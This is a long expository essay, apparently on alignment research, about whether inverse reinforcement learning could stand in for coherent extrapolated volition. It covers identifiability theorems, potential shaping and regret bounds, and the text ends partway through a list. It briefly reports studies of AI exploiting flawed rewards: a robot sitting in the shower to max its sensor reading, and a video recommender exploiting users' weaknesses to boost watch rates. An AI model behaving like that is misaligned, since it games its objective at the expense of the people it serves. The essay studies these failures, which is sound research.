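# Ambitious value learning as a substitute for explicit value extrapolation

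## What is to be learned, and what it would replace

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2004. Nobody has turned it into a procedure that a computer could run.

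Ambitious value learning is a later proposal in AI alignment that might make a procedure for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) unnecessary. From what people do and say, an AI would infer a utility function, a rule that scores whole histories of the world by how much people value them. It would then act to bring about the histories that score highest. If the function captured the values people would endorse given adequate information and thought, it would already contain much of what a CEV procedure would compute.

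### The task that CEV sets

Value extrapolation starts from the problem that doing what someone says may not help them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred's decision was for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, was for box B. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and other editors on LessWrong, a forum much used by alignment researchers, gives a more everyday example. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, reasoning that the person would have asked for lemonade had they known what was there. The friend has extrapolated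 a volition by taking a model of the person's mind, adding a fact, and working out what the person would then want.

Missing facts are only part of the gap between what people ask for and what they would want, and the entry gives three directions in which to extrapolate:

- More knowledge, as with the lemonade.
- More arguments considered. A man bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.
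- More self-knowledge and, to some degree, more self-control. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes, and who believes that the motive is pure goodness of heart, might drop the cause on seeing a printout of the emotions at work and finding bitterness toward people who wear them.

Yudkowsky originally described part of extrapolation as making us "more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

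"Coherent" refers to agreement across humanity. People's extrapolated wishes will not all agree, and the AI is to act only where they do. Nearly everybody's extrapolated self might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips, but there may be no such agreement on pizza toppings, which the AI should then leave alone. The strength and clarity of preferences also count, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. Yudkowsky also named three ways in which an extrapolation can become untrustworthy. It may be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict itself ("muddle"), or be so far from the present person that they could not follow an explanation of it ("distance"). When the distance is long, Yudkowsky would have the AI listen to a warning much more readily than to a positive instruction.

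All this describes what the procedure should output. The 2004 paper openly leaves the procedure itself largely unspecified. The AI takes a readout of Fred's brain state, or an approximate model of his mind, adds whatever else it knows, does "something complicated", and returns a construal of his volition. Calling a process a volition extrapolator does not make it one, and Yudkowsky remarked that one could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

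The LessWrong entry advises against CEV as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI. A CEV agent would pursue an open-ended mission autonomously, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. The goal is also recursive, because how the AI ought to extrapolate people depends partly on how they would want it to. Even terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" appear to be value-laden. Giving a person more self-control, for example, requires deciding which parts of the person ought to govern the others, which is itself a question about values. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, rejects CEV as its target because CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". It settles for a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which help with almost any goal.

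Yudkowsky's plan included learning from the start. He thought extrapolation was hopeless to program in the ordinary way and spoke of teaching it to a generally intelligent AI. The LessWrong entry describes CEV as the top layer of a stack, above an agent that understands what its instructors mean, which in turn rests on a system that learns goals. The learner in that design finds out what the instruction means, whereas ambitious value learning would have it learn the values themselves.

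### A utility function learned from data

The standard definition comes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) starts from the problem that even small errors in a hand-written goal can lead to bad results, so nobody is likely to succeed by thinking hard and writing the right one down. Machine learning is good at using data to narrow a vast space of hypotheses to the correct one, so it might be able to find the right goal too. The AI would then maximize an explicit utility function that it had learned from human behavior. This is ambitious because the function must capture what people care about so well that an AI pursuing it more ably than they can leaves them better off than they could have made themselves.

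Shah treats this as an answer to the specification problem only. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) lists specification as one of three categories of AI safety problem, alongside robustness and assurance. Shah uses the term for the problem of defining the behavior people would want from an AI, as distinct from getting a machine to produce it. A definition can succeed even if no real computer could compute it, as long as it determines in principle what the AI should do.

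Shah grants the learner unlimited computing power and data. Experimenters may even place a person in any simulated environment, however complicated, with false memories of a whole life, and watch what happens. These assumptions set aside three practical problems: a real AI might act on its utility function before it had finished learning it, the function might become invalid in circumstances unlike those it was learned from, and the AI's search might get stuck at a mediocre answer when learning or optimizing the function. The remaining question is whether anyone who had seen everything a person would ever do could say what that person values. If not, better engineering will not make the proposal work.

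One reader of Shah's essay objected that giving someone a different past, as the imagined experiment does, would make them a different person with different values, so the responses might not fit a single utility function. Shah suggested keeping the subject's real memories and starting from their present self. He conceded that if values do change this easily, every plan in which an AI maximizes a utility function has the same problem.

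It is also fair to doubt that there is anything to learn, since people's choices contradict one another and so maximize no utility function. Shah replies that one could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and pick a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. Such a function exists, since one could give the best sequence a score of one and every other sequence zero. But this moves all the difficulty into the ranking. Another reader objected that "best" is a normative word with no test attached to it, and Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. It is therefore easy to show that a target exists, but this leaves open what makes one ranking the right one, which is the question CEV's idealized conditions were meant to answer.

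### Ambitious and narrow learning

Much of the research called value learning does not have this target. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, drew the contrast in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious end of the spectrum, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing that person's goals after their death, and if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. At the narrow end, it learns that someone is trying to make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or to fix a software bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors that the person would recognize as errors, but it does not pursue wildly different short-term goals for the sake of what the person "really" wants.

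The ambitious version requires preferences on the questions where people are least sure of them, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. It must also extend those preferences to unfamiliar questions, such as population ethics (how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist) and which creatures count. Christiano doubts that there is a unified "what I want" in many of these cases, and found it unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. Narrow learning is easier because, where preferences are inconsistent or undetermined, the machine only has to do as well as a person would.

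Christiano nevertheless thinks researchers have dismissed the narrow approach too quickly. People have some clear instrumental goals, such as keeping effective control of the AI systems they use, and an AI could pursue these with great ingenuity while leaving the ultimate questions to its users. Assistants that help with short-term aims might also let people carry out plans far beyond what they could manage alone. On this view, people may not need a CEV substitute for a long time. But an AI that makes its own long-term plans needs a standard for judging them, and a list of short-term tasks doesn't provide one.

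Shah (2019), in *What is narrow value learning?*, distinguishes narrow from ambitious value learning a little differently, by the range of situations in which a system behaves as people want. A system that learns what food somebody likes is very narrow. One that works out a person's life goals and helps with them in the short and long term is much more general, and a system that behaved well on every possible input would come close to the ambitious ideal. By this measure, nearly all existing work on learning preferences is narrow, including most work on the method people usually have in mind when they hope to replace CEV.

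### Policies, rewards and planners

That method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and a car driver can illustrate its vocabulary. The driver's policy is the complete rule stating what she does in every situation on the road. Her reward function scores situations and actions by how much she values them: something for arriving on time, a great deal more for not hitting anyone. Between the two stands the planner, which is the map from her reward function to her policy, and which includes her skill along with her haste and bad habits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy, so that

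p(R) = π.

The driver's values and her way of turning values into action together determine what she does. An observer can see only her actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the computer searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behavior they assumed was optimal, which amounts to assuming a faultless planner. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field in The Gradient, shows the appeal of IRL with the example of driving. Anyone writing a reward function for driving by hand would have to list everything a good driver attends to, then decide how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. IRL estimates these weights from recordings of human drivers.

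In one simple version the reward of a situation s is a weighted sum,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s),

where each φ measures some feature of the situation, such as the car's average speed, and each α is the weight that the algorithm has to find. The algorithm starts with random weights and a random rival policy. It adjusts the weights so that the human's driving outscores the rival by as much as possible, computes the policy that would do best under the new weights, adds that policy to the pool of rivals, and repeats. Many different reward functions can fit the same driving, so Ng and Russell added rules of thumb for choosing among them.

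Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for inferring the driver's reward function instead of copying her behavior. The machine may have to outperform people, work in new environments, or be open to inspection. A copy of the driver's policy would also reproduce her lapses. For alignment, the first reason is decisive, and for a time it made IRL look like the obvious route to a safe superintelligence. Speaking to AXRP (2020), a podcast on AI safety research, Shah recalled the reasoning behind his own early work, which he no longer agreed with. He had thought that a superintelligent system would look like something that maximizes expected utility, so the only open question was which utility function, and IRL was a natural way to supply the right one.

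Earlier doubts concerned the simple form of the plan, in which a robot watches people, learns their reward function and acts on it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human. They thought it was harder to fix the assumption that people act as efficiently as they can, since someone teaching a robot to make coffee will stop to explain and point things out. Inverse reinforcement learning is still used for less ambitious tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews its role in training language models, where developers build reward models from human data.

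### The 2019 question and the unwanted sweets

Jade Bishop stated the hope of replacing CEV with this method most plainly in April 2019, asking LessWrong readers whether IRL could estimate CEV. The forum's shorter wiki entry, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lists the question among related discussions. Bishop imagined a system that fits a reward function to the behavior of everyone it meets and keeps updating it, with a safeguard to stop new data from overwriting old. Researchers had already applied IRL to the movements of streaked shearwaters, a seabird, and Bishop saw no reason in principle why it couldn't be applied to people. As observations accumulated, Bishop argued, the estimate should approach something "good enough" to serve as humanity's CEV. Bishop added that the human brain need not contain a reward function, so long as a neural network could closely approximate human behavior.

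Bishop suggested that if observing people in daily life proved infeasible, a realistic virtual-reality game with many players might provide the data. Bishop also foresaw a more serious problem, which was how anyone would recognize a good approximation to CEV when nobody knows what CEV is. Bishop's answer depends on the assumption that the pooled behavior of many people tends toward what one person would want with all their resources, and that this is the same thing as CEV, though Bishop admitted that the second part might be false. But more observations of people as they are will improve predictions of what people as they are will do. However many times Fred asks for box A, the learner will have no reason to choose box B unless it also models what Fred believes.

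In the comments, Bishop passed on a different objection from a friend, who had bought peanut M&Ms she did not want and only realized it afterwards. In a similar situation in the same place, she had been hungry and had wanted them. She concluded that one has to distinguish intentional, conscious action from the output of a complicated system that sometimes moves the body in ways the person never intended. Confusing the two would do little harm in an AI of merely human ability, which would act like a normal person and occasionally buy sweets against its own wishes, but a superintelligent AI in charge of a utopia might feed everyone peanut M&Ms against their will.

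The woman's policy includes the purchase on both occasions. When she was hungry, it served her reward function. On the other occasion her planner made an error, and a learner that assumes a faultless planner will wrongly infer that she liked sweets at that moment. Bishop accepted the point and traced the error to the original question's premise that human behavior is fundamentally the reasoned pursuit of fixed but unstated goals.

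Being able to tell intentional actions from unintended ones would not make finding humanity's CEV trivial, although the friend went further and held that it would. Fred asked for box A deliberately, and the campaigner against green shoes also acts deliberately. An AI that had separated the woman's slips from her choices would know what she meant to buy, but it would still have to work out what she would want to buy if she knew more, had heard more arguments and understood herself better.

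## Gathering the evidence: what more observation can settle

A learner that watches people can see a great many choices, most of them ordinary. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of IRL, based on 110 million Google Maps trips. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. A learner could also ask people to compare two courses of action, or change their surroundings and watch what they do differently.

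More observations of the same kind show more precisely what a person does. If she follows one fixed rule, possibly with an element of chance, and keeps returning to every situation, then how often she takes each action in each one converges on her policy, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Enough data therefore determines her policy, but learning what she values requires a further inference from that policy to a reward function.

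### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano isolated this further inference by imagining a learner with unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what a person would do after making any sequence of observations. The learner must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because real learners also have to predict people from limited data with limited computers. A reply to Christiano's essay on the AI Alignment Forum equates the problem with ambitious value learning under Shah's idealized assumptions.

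Christiano nevertheless considers the problem wide open, and thinks it would be very hard even if the person made only fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. The table contains the person's answer to every question she could be asked, including what she wants, but it does not show which answers to believe. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added, and Christiano is unsure whether there is any good answer to what a "perfect" human would do. A principled answer to what the brain is optimizing would most likely be something like reproductive success, which no one wants the AI to pursue. Cognitive science might one day supply a better answer, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

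He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple account of their errors is about right. Inferring goals can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

### Rewards that fit the same behavior

Some of the difficulty would remain even if people never made mistakes. The theorems on this use a standard model, the Markov decision process. A person in a state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and receives a reward. She discounts future rewards, so a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1.

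If she values everything at zero, nothing she could do is worse than anything else. The all-zero reward therefore makes every policy optimal, including the one that the learner observed. Ng and Russell called the existence of many such fitting rewards "degeneracy", and characterized the whole set. For rewards that depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

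Here P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under her policy, P_a holds those that would apply if she took action a instead, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to her. The condition requires that no departure from her policy would make her better off. It restricts R to a region of possible rewards that always includes R = 0.

Rescaling is a milder ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change an optimal person's choices. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. This is harmless when an AI serves one person, but it would matter if a substitute for CEV added up many people's reward functions, because the sum depends on the units chosen for each person.

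Potential shaping changes the apparent values much more. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to the reward without altering which policies are optimal:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The additions cancel along any course of action. She gains the potential of each state when she arrives and loses it at the next step, leaving only −Φ of the state in which she started. Every plan open to her from that starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change is safe without more knowledge of the environment.

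A world with two states is enough to show this. A woman is either at home or in the park, and each evening she chooses to stay or move. Let γ be ½, and let the potential be 0 at home and −4 in the park.

| Where she is | What she does | R | Added by shaping | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Walks to the park | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Home | Stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Park | Stays | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Park | Walks home | 0 | +4 | 4 |

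Under R, walking to the park and staying there is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Under R′ it is worth −1 + 3(½ + ¼ + …) = 2. Putting off the walk for one evening is worth 1 under both. From the park, every plan is worth 4 more under R′ than under R, so staying is still the best choice. The same behavior is therefore optimal under both functions, even though the woman enjoys the walk under R and only puts up with it for the sake of the park under R′.

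Occasional mistakes do not help to tell the two women apart, at least if people are noisily rational, as is usually assumed. A noisily rational person takes better actions more often and errs less as the gap in value between her options grows. Shaping leaves these gaps unchanged, so both women would make mistakes equally often.

### Watching the same person elsewhere

Suppose the park closes its gate, so that anyone who sets out for it ends the evening back at home. If the rewards in the table depend on what the woman does and not on where she ends up, the one who enjoys walking will still go out and the other will stay in. The learner can then tell them apart, which it could not do from any number of evenings with the gate open. This test would fail if the rewards depended on the whole transition, including where she ends up. Shaping would then not change her choices even with the gate closed,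 and the learner would have to find out how she chooses when she discounts the future differently.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the ambiguities by whether further experiments can remove them. A reward is unidentifiable when the evidence, however much of it there is, does not determine it. "Representational" unidentifiability covers rescaled rewards and the all-zero reward, which fit an optimal agent's behavior in any environment. "Experimental" unidentifiability arises when two truly different rewards both fit the behavior seen so far, and it disappears when the learner watches the agent in enough well-chosen environments.

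In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, sometimes passing a square y. It may value only x, or it may also value y a little. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too, and another maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

Amin and Singh then gave the experimenter complete control over where each action leads. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and halves the candidates for the best state with each experiment. The same procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and so learns where that state's reward lies between the worst and the best. The number of experiments grows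 only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error. For a world of a million states, about fifty experiments would determine every reward to within a thousandth of the range.

This result is encouraging for ambitious value learning, because Shah's learner may place people in any simulated environment and Christiano's lookup table already contains their responses. But the result assumes that the agent always chooses optimally, that reward depends only on the state, and that the learner sees the whole policy. Amin and Singh thought such control over the environment was unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. The best method using a single maze still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

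### What the theorems need

Cao and colleagues obtained similar results for agents that are noisily rational. Their agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and λ sets the size of the bonus. For a policy π that gives every action some probability, they proved that one can choose any function v of the state and find exactly one reward function f that fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

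where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. The function v gives the long-run value of being in each state, which nobody observes. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n numbers remain free. In the world of home and park, those are the two potentials.

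A second environment removes this freedom. If the learner sees the policy for the same reward under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or under two discount factors, it can recover the reward up to an added constant. "Sufficiently different" means that no pair of non-constant value functions could produce the same adjustment to the reward in both settings. In the two-state world, closing the gate is enough. A deadline can do the same within one environment, because people weigh the future differently as the end approaches. Cao and colleagues' result for deadlines requires that the reward stay the same over time, that the value of the final state be known, and that the person's actions vary enough in where they lead.

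The learner must also know λ, the discount factors and the transition probabilities, and the person must know those probabilities too. Economists call this last assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. Fred's false belief about the diamond violates it. A learner that credited him with true beliefs would conclude that he preferred the contents of box A to a diamond. When the reward is known, one can sometimes infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that took the reward to be winning the game and recovered the players' beliefs about where to serve. But a learner trying to discover what somebody wants from life cannot assume that it already knows the reward.

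In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked when the remaining ambiguity does harm. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they let rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the state and the action. A diner might regularly order the dish of the day, which is fish half the time and meat the other half. Her orders reveal only how much she values the two on average. She might love fish and dislike meat, or the reverse. Skalse and colleagues proved that a noisily rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes of this kind, which shift reward between an action's possible outcomes but keep the average the same. This ambiguity does no harm as long as the AI acts in the environment where it learned, because a policy that is optimal there for any reward that fits is also optimal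 for the true one.

If the kitchen switches to serving only fish, the AI can't tell what the dish is worth to her. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's consequences change, the rewards that fit the old behavior can assign that action any expected value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if the new environment differs even slightly in a single state, some of the rewards that fit the old behavior are as far apart there as the paper's distance measure permits. The same happens if the discount factor changes slightly, provided that actions affect what happens next.

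These worst-case results show that some of the rewards that fit are bad, but not that a sensible algorithm would choose one. They also do not contradict Cao and colleagues, whose learner sees behavior in both environments and considers a narrower class of rewards. Still, an AI that went far beyond what people can do would often act in circumstances where nobody had observed people, and its designers' assumptions would then determine which of the fitting rewards it preferred.

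Other evidence can help, but it requires its own assumptions. People's comparisons between short stretches of behavior can determine the reward completely, except for events that cannot happen, if the chance of a wrong answer depends in a specific way on how close in value the two options are. Error-free comparisons would reveal less because they only rank the options, whereas the frequency of errors shows how much better one option is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default.

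Recent work has extended the limits more than it has lifted them:

- *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behavior in one environment identifies rewards for states and actions only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is".
- *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries the result over to much more general spaces of states and actions, where rewards for events that the person never encounters are free as well.
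- *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for finite amounts of data, but for recovering one chosen representative of the rewards that fit.
- *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same features and different layouts. Teaching in one yields a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

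For a learner with a limited budget, the last result makes the choice of environment at least as important as the amount of data. Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. That leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the policy has independent numbers, so the learner can solve for them. Rawat and Rust point out that if the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behavior perfectly.

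### Accuracy leads to imitation

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies the simplest reward that fits a noisily rational person as the logarithm of her policy. If the woman walks to the park on nine evenings out of ten, this reward is −0.11 for walking and −2.30 for staying in. This reward reproduces her behavior exactly, but it only restates that behavior, so a perfect fit can mean little. Choosing it amounts to assuming that she looks no further than the next step, an assumption that Cao and colleagues find hidden in many IRL methods.

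Christiano's argument about imitation applies to any way of modeling people. Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, which is the right aim if the AI only has to perform as well as an expert. But a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to "human mimicry and no farther". The most important and hardest-to-control uses of AI require better decisions than any available human could make. To make such decisions, the AI needs to know which parts of the person's policy to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair" of IRL.

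The noisy-rationality assumption already contains such a model. If it holds for the woman at home, the one evening in ten she stays in is a mistake, and an AI could serve her better by sending her to the park every time. But if she stays in because she likes an occasional quiet evening, the AI's correction would take away something she values. Both explanations predict that she walks nine evenings in ten, so watching more evenings will not show which is right.

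Ordinary machine learning also cannot find the right model of error by itself, because it is usually judged by accuracy, and a model can predict good and bad decisions equally well. Christiano doubts that writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of their behavior. He expects normal progress in AI to bring good predictions of people and good imitations of experts anyway, and is most interested in what alignment needs beyond that. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's unknown irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity, which observing the person in more environments may not remove.

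## Testing whether behavior determines values

Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume the learner knows a person's whole policy π. Suppose that person is the woman who bought the peanut M&Ms. The learner also knows how the world responds to her actions, so it only has to work out what she values and how well she pursues it. Watching her in other surroundings would only add situations to her policy, and in each one the learner would still see what she chose but not whether she chose well.

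### Every reward function fits every policy

In the model, a policy π assigns one action to every state, and a reward function R gives each action in each state a score between −1 and 1. A planner p is any map from reward functions to policies, whether flawless, forgetful or perverse. A decomposition of π is a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function, including R. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the theorem means that complete knowledge of what a person would do doesn't rule out any reward function.

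The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. An IRL method that assumes a particular planner can therefore return a reward function whenever that planner can produce the observed behavior, so getting one is no evidence that the assumed planner is correct. For example, a method that assumed the woman always buys what she most dislikes would also return a reward function, which together with that assumption would predict her purchases perfectly.

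Reasoning in probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. To judge how well a reward function R explains her behavior, the learner has to average over all the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners and P(p) is the probability of each planner before the learner has seen anything. Her behavior can't supply these starting probabilities, and without them the left-hand side is undefined.

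Armstrong and Mindermann regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nothing about what ought to be follows from what is without some extra assumption. Here a person's behavior is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, since what she wants is arguably a fact about her, which a psychologist could report without endorsing it. But an "ought" enters once the learner classifies one of her choices as a mistake, because that requires a standard for how she should have chosen.

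The essay in which Armstrong presented the argument to a general audience, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, illustrates it with a machine that has no hidden parts. An agent called H can press button 0 or button 1. It starts with button 0 and changes to the other button each time an outside observer presses a third button, X. After many turns it shuts off. Three reward functions look natural for H:

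- It values presses of button 0. The observer's button then works like coercive brain surgery, which makes H act against its values.
- It values presses of button 1. The observer's button then frees H from something like tiresome social obligations.
- It values whichever button it is currently pressing. The observer's button then changes what H enjoys, and H is always rational.

One reader replied that this way of thinking doesn't apply to such a device, any more than it applies to a retractable pen. Armstrong answered that many human values behave like H, especially those that people haven't examined much, because considerations of doubtful relevance sway them. Another reader proposed chess programs as a better example, since their goals seem plain. But a program that keeps its bishops may have that as its goal, or its goal may be to win and its estimate of the bishops' value may be badly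 programmed.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the woman buys the sweets whether she is hungry or full. In each situation, buying is worth either +1 or −1 to her and leaving is worth 0. The table shows three decompositions that predict both purchases.

| Decomposition | How she chooses | Buying when hungry | Buying when full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational and fond of sweets | Takes the option worth more | +1 | +1 |
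| Habit-driven when full | Takes the option worth more when hungry, buys regardless when full | +1 | −1 |
| Anti-rational | Takes the option worth less | −1 | −1 |

The middle row roughly matches her own account of the purchase she regretted. A woman who buys out of habit when hungry and chooses rationally when full would have the remaining pattern of signs, −1 and +1.

Now suppose an AI has to choose for her. Regret is the value she loses when the AI does not follow the best policy for her true reward function. If the AI buys with probability q in some situation, she loses 1 − q when buying is worth +1 and q when it is worth −1. The larger of these losses is always at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only if the AI flips a coin (q = 0.5). If the AI commits to one action in each situation, she might lose nothing, but she might also lose 2, for example if it buys twice when she would rather have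 left both times. The safest policy is to flip a coin in both situations, and she then loses 1 in total whatever the signs, which is half of the worst possible loss.

The same is true in general. Write σ for the AI's policy, V(σ, R) for the total value it brings her if her reward function is R, and V*(R) for the most that any policy could bring. The regret is

Reg(σ, R) = V*(R) − V(σ, R),

and whatever policy σ the AI follows,

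max Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(σ′, R),

where the maximum on the left runs over all reward functions and the one on the right over all reward functions and all policies σ′.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had proved this bound for a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. In its example, a household robot gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, perhaps because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot does badly by staying there if that reading is false, and by leaving to bake cakes if the shower really is good and the cake reading is false. Without more information, it can't tell which to do.

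Their proof pairs every reward function with its opposite, and it carries over to preferences. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behavior as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel. The AI sees the same evidence in both cases and so follows the same policy σ. Whatever that policy is worth under R, it is worth the negative of that under −R. Adding the two regrets therefore gives

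Reg(σ, R) + Reg(σ, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R).

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst any policy could do under R, which is the largest regret R allows. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be at least half of this gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

A NIPS reviewer (2018) pointed out that the paper's bound could be adapted from the earlier result with little work, and advised giving it less emphasis than the results on simplicity. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem about the share of attainable value that a policy loses. In its example, the AI can be in either of two states, but only one has any value and the AI doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state is valuable.

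These are worst cases over a very wide range of reward functions, and a small amount of knowledge is enough to avoid them. If the AI knew only that the woman likes sweets when she is hungry, it could buy them then without risk, flip a coin to decide whether to buy them when she is full, and never lose more than 0.5. The theorem therefore shows that the AI must get such knowledge from somewhere other than her behavior, not that helping people is impossible.

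Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a milder case of confusing behavior with values. A system picks one video a day from a thousand for each of 150 users. The chance that a user watches to the end depends equally on how well the video fits the user's preferences and how well it exploits the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. A system with information about both, which chose the video each user was most likely to finish, got users to finish about 77% of the time but left them about 2.4 units of value worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video each user would prefer got them to finish only 46% of the time but left them about 3 units better off. Gorman and Armstrong picked the formula for value themselves, so the sizes of these numbers mean little, but the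 example shows how an AI that predicts people very well could still serve them badly.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

When several hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. It seems reasonable to hope that a learner could do the same, and Armstrong at first thought that this might work. For example, the hypothesis that a woman likes sweets and sometimes buys them out of habit seems simpler than the hypothesis that she hates everything she does and does it anyway.

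To test the idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then constructed three decompositions that they call degenerate:

- (p_π, 0). She values nothing, and her planner returns π regardless. An AI that adopted the zero reward would have no reason to do one thing for her rather than another.
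- (p_g, R_π). The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever she does in each state and 0 to everything else, and the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate score. An AI maximizing R_π would copy her, including the sweets she didn't want.
- (−p_g, −R_π). Everything she does scores −1 and everything else scores 0, and she always takes the action with the lowest score. An AI maximizing −R_π would avoid whatever she would have done.

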